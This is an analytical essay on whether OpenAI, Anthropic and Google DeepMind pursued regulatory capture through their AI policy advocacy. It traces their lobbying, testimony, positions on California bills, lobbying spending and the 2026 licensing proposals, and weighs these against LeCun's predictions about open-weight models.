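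Vranken also describes lobbying by European companies. Mistral, the French open-weight developer, hired Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, who helped persuade the French government to oppose rules on foundation models. The German start-up Aleph Alpha lobbied the German government. If duties on foundation models had mainly protected the established American companies, those companies should have defended the duties against challengers like Mistral. Vranken reports that the big firms instead resisted them in private, although OpenAI had told Time that it supported the foundation-model category.

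OpenAI told Time that European policymakers had asked for the overview in September 2022, that the draft had changed substantially since, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. "What they're saying is basically: trust us to self-regulate," Leufer said, adding that the company boasted about its safety measures but refused to let legislators make them a legal minimum. That criticism is slightly unfair, because OpenAI had offered periodic assessments and mitigation as legal conditions for an exemption, although its white paper did not propose that anyone outside the company check them.

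### Distant rules and near ones

OpenAI might have changed its mind in the eight months between the white paper and Altman's Senate testimony, since ChatGPT had made its technology far more influential and its models had improved. But its resistance to European rules had not ended by the time Altman testified. Later in May 2023, he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat and said that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

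This evidence counts against claim (b). OpenAI fought the high-risk label even though, with Microsoft's money, it could have afforded compliance far more easily than a start-up. The lobbying better fits regulatory capture through weak rules, but only if the changes harmed the public. That is plausible for the broad exemption OpenAI sought, but hard to believe for the change concerning job descriptions.

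Critics reconcile the two positions by pointing out that the licences Altman described to the Senate were for future systems, whereas the European duties would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling. By supporting the first and resisting the second, a company can look responsible while legislators spend their time on future dangers, whose regulation would not yet cost it anything. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told the Los Angeles Times that Altman and others who warn of existential threats put the regulatory focus on the horizon instead of the present.

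However, someone who sincerely feared future systems could hold the same two views. GPT-3 was not going to escape anyone's control, and it is consistent to think that a weak model needs few rules and a very powerful one needs many. The two explanations lead to different predictions only when rules for powerful systems are close to being adopted, at which point a sincere company should accept them and a strategic one should find objections. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) records that OpenAI later opposed SB 53, a light-touch California bill that Anthropic backed, which gives the critics some support.

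The European lobbying could still have hurt small companies, though not in the way LeCun described. When duties move from the maker of a model to the firms that apply it, they often move from a large company to small ones. Suppose 200 firms build hiring tools on the same model and each spends €50,000 testing it for bias. Together they spend €10 million, mostly repeating one another's work, and they can't see the model's training data. The maker might have done the job once for €1 million. But as the American government argued, the maker may not know how its customers use the model, so it can't do all of the testing either.

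Shifting the burden this way saves the model's maker money but doesn't keep out rivals. The burden falls on the maker's customers, who may buy less as a result. This approach also resembles the product regulation LeCun favored.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy proposal of 2023 was modest. In April, *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) urged Congress to increase funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. The company argued that the field lacked agreed methods for measuring the risks of AI, which regulators need in order to enforce safety limits. It said that calls for a new agency or a pause in development had merit, but that funding NIST was simpler and "shovel ready". In an accompanying memo, it asked for $15 million more than in 2023 and 22 additional positions, which would double NIST's staff on AI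 programmes.

Jack Clark, the co-founder who objected to licensing, admitted in VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost* that it was "a little weird" for a company like his to propose more money for NIST. Without it, he said, measurement would be "solely driven by industry actors". He also worried about "industrial capture", in which a few private companies come to dominate AI research because only they can afford it, and he wanted government and universities to be able to train frontier models themselves. Companies that hope to control a regulator usually prefer it to depend on them for expertise, so the proposal counts in Anthropic's favour. But Anthropic risked little by supporting it, because NIST's standards are mostly voluntary and a better-funded NIST would not by itself have stopped the company from releasing anything.

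Clark objected to licensing in June, a month after Altman's testimony. Politico's article on the Horizon fellows, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reports that he tweeted his opposition because licensing "looks like picking winners". LeCun made the same complaint, and Clark was a founder of one of the companies LeCun accused. One founder's tweet does not establish company policy, and Anthropic declined to comment on the record when Politico asked about its goals in Washington. Clark also had an interest in opposing licensing, because Anthropic was two years old, trying to catch up with OpenAI, and could not be sure that a licensing agency would pick it.

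Not everyone connected with Anthropic agreed with Clark. Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, recommended licensing to Congress that year. In September he became one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. RAND told Politico that he had no financial interest in the role.

The company's fullest statement in 2023 was the testimony its chief executive gave to the Senate on 25 July. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, warned that within two to three years AI systems might be able to help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. He had three recommendations:

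- The United States should secure the supply chain for AI, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers.
- New and more powerful models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release.
- The government should fund research on testing, with NIST overseeing the process.

Amodei did not mention licences, but his second recommendation comes close to one, because a company that may not release a model until it has passed the tests in effect needs the government's permission. Unlike Altman, he proposed no new agency and did not ask for a power to revoke a company's right to operate. But Altman had promised a separate framework for less capable models. Amodei suggested that Congress go beyond the White House's voluntary commitments by "mandating these tests for all models", and did not say how small a model would have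 to be to be exempt.

His testimony also listed "uncontrolled release" alongside theft as a way that a trained model could leave American control, and warned that bad actors could repurpose open-source models once these became powerful enough. "Uncontrolled release" might mean only an accidental leak, but if it includes deliberate publication, securing the supply chain would mean restricting open releases like Meta's Llama. Of Anthropic's statements that year, this part of his testimony fits claim (b) best, and Clark's tweet fits it worst.

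Amodei acknowledged that such strict tests might slow AI development substantially, and said this "may be a necessary outcome". A slowdown would have hurt Anthropic too, but it had launched Claude 2 that same month, so it would have had a model to sell during any delay.

### Google and DeepMind

Unlike OpenAI, Google did not favour a new agency for AI. In June 2023, responding to a request for comments from the US Commerce Department, it recommended a "hub-and-spoke" system, which it said it preferred to a "Department of AI". NIST would provide technical guidance from the centre, and the existing regulators of fields such as banking and medicine would oversee AI in their own areas. IBM had recommended a similar arrangement to the Senate in May. The system suited Google, which had dealt with those regulators for years, but it offered no obvious barrier against competitors, because sectoral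 regulators oversee how a bank or hospital uses AI, not who may train a model.

That comment came from the parent company. Hassabis, who ran its AI laboratory, talked more about international bodies. In an interview with *The Guardian* published five days before LeCun's post, he proposed starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports on the state of the science. He suggested that an international research centre for AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, might follow, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency that would audit AI systems. Only the last might keep anyone out of the market, since the atomic agency exists partly to stop dangerous technology from spreading, but Hassabis mentioned it as a distant possibility.

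Some DeepMind employees went further than either. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out how governments might regulate models that could endanger public safety. Two of its 24 authors, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho, worked at Google DeepMind, and four listed OpenAI among their affiliations. The paper called for standards for frontier developers, duties to register and report to regulators, and some means of enforcement. It considered both penalties and licences, which a developer might need to release a frontier model widely and possibly to train one. Its case for licensing training was that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that companies use models internally before releasing them.

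They also anticipated much of LeCun's complaint. They wrote that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and that imposing it on the systems of 2023 could burden developers excessively. They proposed subsidies to help small companies comply. They warned that regulators with too little expertise are prone to capture, and suggested remedies such as independent experts and a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they oversaw. They conceded that regulation "can increase the power of incumbents" even when regulators are competent, and said that its designers should actively combat this. They left open the details that would determine how well these measures worked.

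The paper by Anderljung and colleagues is poor evidence of what Google wanted. It states that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer, and Google's own comment a month earlier had leaned against a dedicated regulator. The paper is somewhat better evidence of what OpenAI wanted, because OpenAI's chief executive had already asked for licences and the company presented the paper on its website. No author came from Anthropic, though the acknowledgements thank Clark for feedback.

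### Three companies, three proposals

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were asking for different things, although LeCun's post described Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as engaged in a single effort. OpenAI wanted a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences. Anthropic wanted compulsory tests under an existing agency, and one of its founders publicly opposed licensing. Google wanted existing regulators to share the work. If the three companies had been coordinating to keep competitors out, they would presumably have asked for the same rules.

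Google and Anthropic had financial ties. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the July hearing, Josh Hawley pressed Amodei about Google's reported $300 million investment in Anthropic, and Amodei agreed that a stake of at least 10 per cent sounded broadly correct. He said that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship mainly concerned hardware. Hawley replied that control of the technology by "just a handful of companies and governments" was a huge problem. Google stood to gain if Anthropic prospered, which slightly weakens the argument based on the two companies' disagreements, but nothing in the exchange suggests that Google had a say in Anthropic's policy proposals.

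The three men were closest in their unease about powerful models spreading beyond their makers' control. Altman's revocable licences, Amodei's "uncontrolled release" and Hassabis's concern about proliferation could all have led to limits on open-weight models at the frontier. None of them asked for a ban, but at the July hearing Bengio, who worked for none of their companies, told the senators that an immediate fix was "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He said governments could act on this because so few companies could train them.

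## How commentators judged the charge and how its predictions fared

Some observers reached LeCun's verdict five months before he did. When Altman proposed licences in May 2023, Shoshana Weissmann of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor, immediately saw rent-seeking, the economist's term for making money through government favours instead of better products. People could be suspicious without knowing Altman's motives, because the leader of a market was asking the government to decide who else could enter it. The R Street Institute has also cast AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in Yandle's story. Researchers who studied corporate lobbying mostly reached a different view.

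### Seventeen interviews

Kevin Wei, the first author of the study by Wei and colleagues, held 17 interviews with AI policy specialists in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with think-tank staff in the EU and Britain. He did not contact anyone who worked at the time for a developer of general-purpose AI. He asked each specialist what the companies wanted, showed them a table of ways industries influence policy, and asked which mattered most.

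Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Examples included telling officials that regulation would lose the United States a race with China, and publishing voluntary safety policies that then become the starting point for law. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners. Ten named academic capture, in which companies use their money and computing power to steer research, and nine said companies withheld information that regulators needed.

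Most did not think that US policy was already captured. They feared weak requirements, exemptions for particular companies, and rules that apply to the firms using a model but not to its maker. OpenAI had sought roughly the last of these in Brussels. Only three discussed using regulation against competitors. One of them said AI companies weren't trying to build regulatory moats because their products were not yet commercially successful, a reason that no longer holds. Another said that barriers to entry hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The former congressional staffer came closest to LeCun's view, and thought large companies might want their existing practices written into law so that competitors would have to match them.

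Wei's sample is small and not random. People who study technology policy at think tanks often want more regulation and so worry about getting too little. The sample includes no start-up founders or open-weight developers, who would be the first to run into a barrier. Wei was a fellow at RAND, whose head had recommended licensing to Congress and sat on Anthropic's trust, and gifts from RAND's supporters funded the work. Two co-authors coded the transcripts independently and agreed closely, which reduces the risk that they misread the interviews but does not correct for who was interviewed. The study is good evidence of what informed outsiders saw in early 2024, which was mostly not what LeCun had described.

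### Later scholarship

The industry's history also makes LeCun's charge less likely at the outset. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) observed that technology firms had in recent decades been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory moats. They had more often turned existing rules to their advantage. Ball nonetheless opposed a central AI regulator, partly because lawyers, doctors and media companies, whose work AI threatens, could lobby it to hold the technology back. His observation also can't explain away Altman's request for licences, which he made under oath.

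Theorists are more pessimistic. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) gives reasons to think the AI industry is especially prone to capture. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on it to argue against laws written for particular technologies and for relying on general law, such as the law of fraud and negligence. A badly designed rule may be worth a great deal to a few large firms and cost each member of the public very little, so the firms lobby and the public doesn't. Regulators who lack expertise then turn to the same firms for guidance. This reasoning is sound, but it predicts only who will influence the rules, not whether they will push for stricter or weaker ones.

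Safety language can also work against regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how this happens with tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies present the tests as rigorous, so a promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level looks sufficient. They also call the science of testing "nascent", and therefore too young for binding law. Both claims favour voluntary commitments. OpenAI used the word "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government. Amodei used it about a California bill in 2024, calling the early state of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

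If Yew and Judge are right, talk of danger served the companies, as the mild reading of claim (c) holds, but it did so by keeping rules away. They do not say that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. They make a similar complaint about openness, which LeCun champions. Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it mattered to innovation, and the final Act exempts much of it.

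Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, annotated 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common accompanying justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires regulatory restraint; extinction was not among them. The researchers did not try to measure how much capture occurs, but if fear of catastrophe had been the industry's main instrument, it should have been one of the most common justifications.

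Companies had less power than scholars feared to overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else could match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,664 public comments from 40 federal consultations on AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society and government bodies cited more research and law. This eases the concern about written comments but not about private meetings, which leave no such record.

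### How massive was the lobbying?

LeCun said that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying". Judged by spending on US federal lobbying, the description fits Google, but it fits LeCun's own employer, Meta, better. Axios (2024) compiled the disclosures for 2023. For Anthropic's spending that year, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $210,000, while *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gives $280,000. The figures for early 2026 come from the *Financial Times*, as reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, except Meta's, which is from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

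| Company | 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million | $7.1 million in the first quarter alone |
| Google | $12 million | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | $9 million | about $5 million |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $2.22 million |
| Anthropic | $210,000 or $280,000 | $3.53 million |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $12.5 million on lobbying in 2023, and Meta alone spent about 50% more than that. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $500,000, less than the $950,000 spent by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed licensing.

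These totals are a crude measure. They cover everything a company lobbies about, and much of what Google and Meta spent had nothing to do with AI. They also leave out lobbying in Brussels and London, grants to think tanks, and the access Altman got by being famous. Even so, claim (a) fails as LeCun worded it. The three companies did lobby, but two of them spent very little, and other companies lobbied too.

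The two smaller companies have since closed much of the gap. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta still spent the most of any Big Tech firm that quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

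OpenAI and Anthropic lobby on different issues. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms* that Anthropic concentrates on export controls and safety standards, and OpenAI on copyright, energy and data centres. Export controls deserve more attention in this debate because they make it harder for Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models, to buy advanced chips. The controls therefore hamper the competitors LeCun wanted to protect, whatever Anthropic's reasons for supporting them. However, the case for them rests on national security and has won support in both parties.

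The AI industry now spends far more on elections than on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The donors backed different sides. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded a group that opposes state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to one that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

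### The campaign against licences

By 2024 the opponents of licensing had organised. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) described how IBM, Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned in Washington, playing down catastrophic risk and promoting open models and competition with China. Andreessen Horowitz had already announced that it would fund candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". One specialist told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Yew and Judge report that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes IBM and Meta, asked California for open-source exceptions throughout its main AI safety bill.

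These companies had as much to gain from defeating licensing requirements as OpenAI had from getting them. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains a model, Meta was giving models away, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups. They were also on the winning side. The British summit of November 2023 opened with 28 countries backing a paper that called for closer scrutiny of the next generation of models, but Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* relays a Bloomberg report that participants in the closed sessions mostly agreed on tackling nearer-term harms. Neither Congress nor any state has since passed a licensing statute for AI models.

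California came closest to strict rules. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and exposed those developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but in September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI opposed it. Google took no prominent position, though trade groups that represent the company opposed the bill.

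SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with claim (b). Its threshold spared small firms, and Meta, the main American rival with open weights, strongly disliked it. A company seeking a legal barrier against Meta would have had reason to support the bill, yet two of the three accused laboratories fought it. LeCun's defenders could fairly reply that the bill exposed large developers to liability without the protection of a licence, so the laboratories also had an interest in opposing it. But they would then have to concede that the laboratories did not want strict rules as such.

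Altman had reversed his position by 8 May 2025, when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired it, asked what would happen if America adopted a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous" and that he wanted a single light-touch federal framework.

Neither side can easily explain Altman's reversal on licensing. If he had wanted licences to keep out open-weight rivals, he had more reason to want them in 2025, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a free model close to OpenAI's best. He also had more reason if he feared what powerful models could do, since the models had become more powerful. The simplest explanation is that the politics had changed, as senators of both parties were keen on licensing in 2023 but the party in power opposed it in 2025.

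### The accusation returns

After OpenAI stopped asking for licences, the accusers turned to Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had objected to licensing in 2023.

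According to the Washington Examiner, Amodei replied with a blog post that stressed Anthropic's cooperation with the Trump administration. He also pointed out that the main duties in SB 53 do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good answer to Sacks. SB 53 does not require developers to get permission to release a model or restrict open weights, so it is hard to see which companies it would keep out of the market.

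LeCun repeated his charge the next month. Anthropic had reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state used its model Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign, and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, called for urgent regulation. LeCun told Murphy that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", who were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. But the hackers had used a closed model on Anthropic's own servers, an unlikely example for a company to choose if it wanted to frighten people about open weights. The danger was also more credible than LeCun thought, since fears about cyberattacks led the American government to restrict or delay new models twice in the summer of 2026.

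### The proposals of July 2026

Those two interventions brought the laboratories back to asking for regulation. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes proposals that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published within five weeks. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a body that could limit access to the most dangerous ones. They disagreed about who should run it:

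- Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day.
- Hassabis wanted a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of selling a model.
- Altman wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

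This revives LeCun's 2023 argument about barriers to entry in a stronger form. In 2023 the three companies were asking for different things, which was evidence against a common plan. Now they largely agreed, and Clark called Hassabis's framework "excellent". Amodei, who had not asked for a new agency in 2023, was asking for one stronger than Altman's. Axios points out that the big laboratories already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires, and that start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder. Hassabis's version raises a further concern because the companies would pay their own examiner.

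The timing suggests another motive, though. The government had already held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and no statute set out what either company had to do. A firm in that position has reason to want written rules even if they keep no competitor out. The proposals were also aimed at a small class of frontier models, so most start-ups would never have to deal with the regulator. It is unclear which motive mattered more, but people who dismissed the capture charge in 2023 because the laboratories couldn't agree on a policy can no longer rely on that argument.

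### What became of open-weight models

LeCun's most specific prediction, that open-source AI would be "regulated out of existence", has not come true. In August 2025 OpenAI, one of the companies he accused, released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019.

American businesses have adopted open-weight models too, including Chinese ones. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress that year, would bar most federal use of Chinese AI. The bill would hurt some open-weight models, but its motive is rivalry with China, not fear of human extinction. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models.

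LeCun could say that he forecast the disappearance of open models only if the laboratories' campaign succeeded, and that it didn't succeed, partly because people like him fought it. That defense is logically fair, but it means that events never tested the forecast, so the survival of open models is no evidence that the danger was real.

LeCun also predicted that a few companies would control AI, and at the frontier this has partly come true. In the summer of 2026, Axios described Hassabis, Altman and Amodei as the three men "racing hardest to build superhuman AI". LeCun had named the same three, but their companies reached that position without a licensing law. The cost of training, which Altman had expected to limit the field, explains their lead better than regulation does. The government's improvised approvals of 2026 can't explain it either, because they held back Anthropic and OpenAI.
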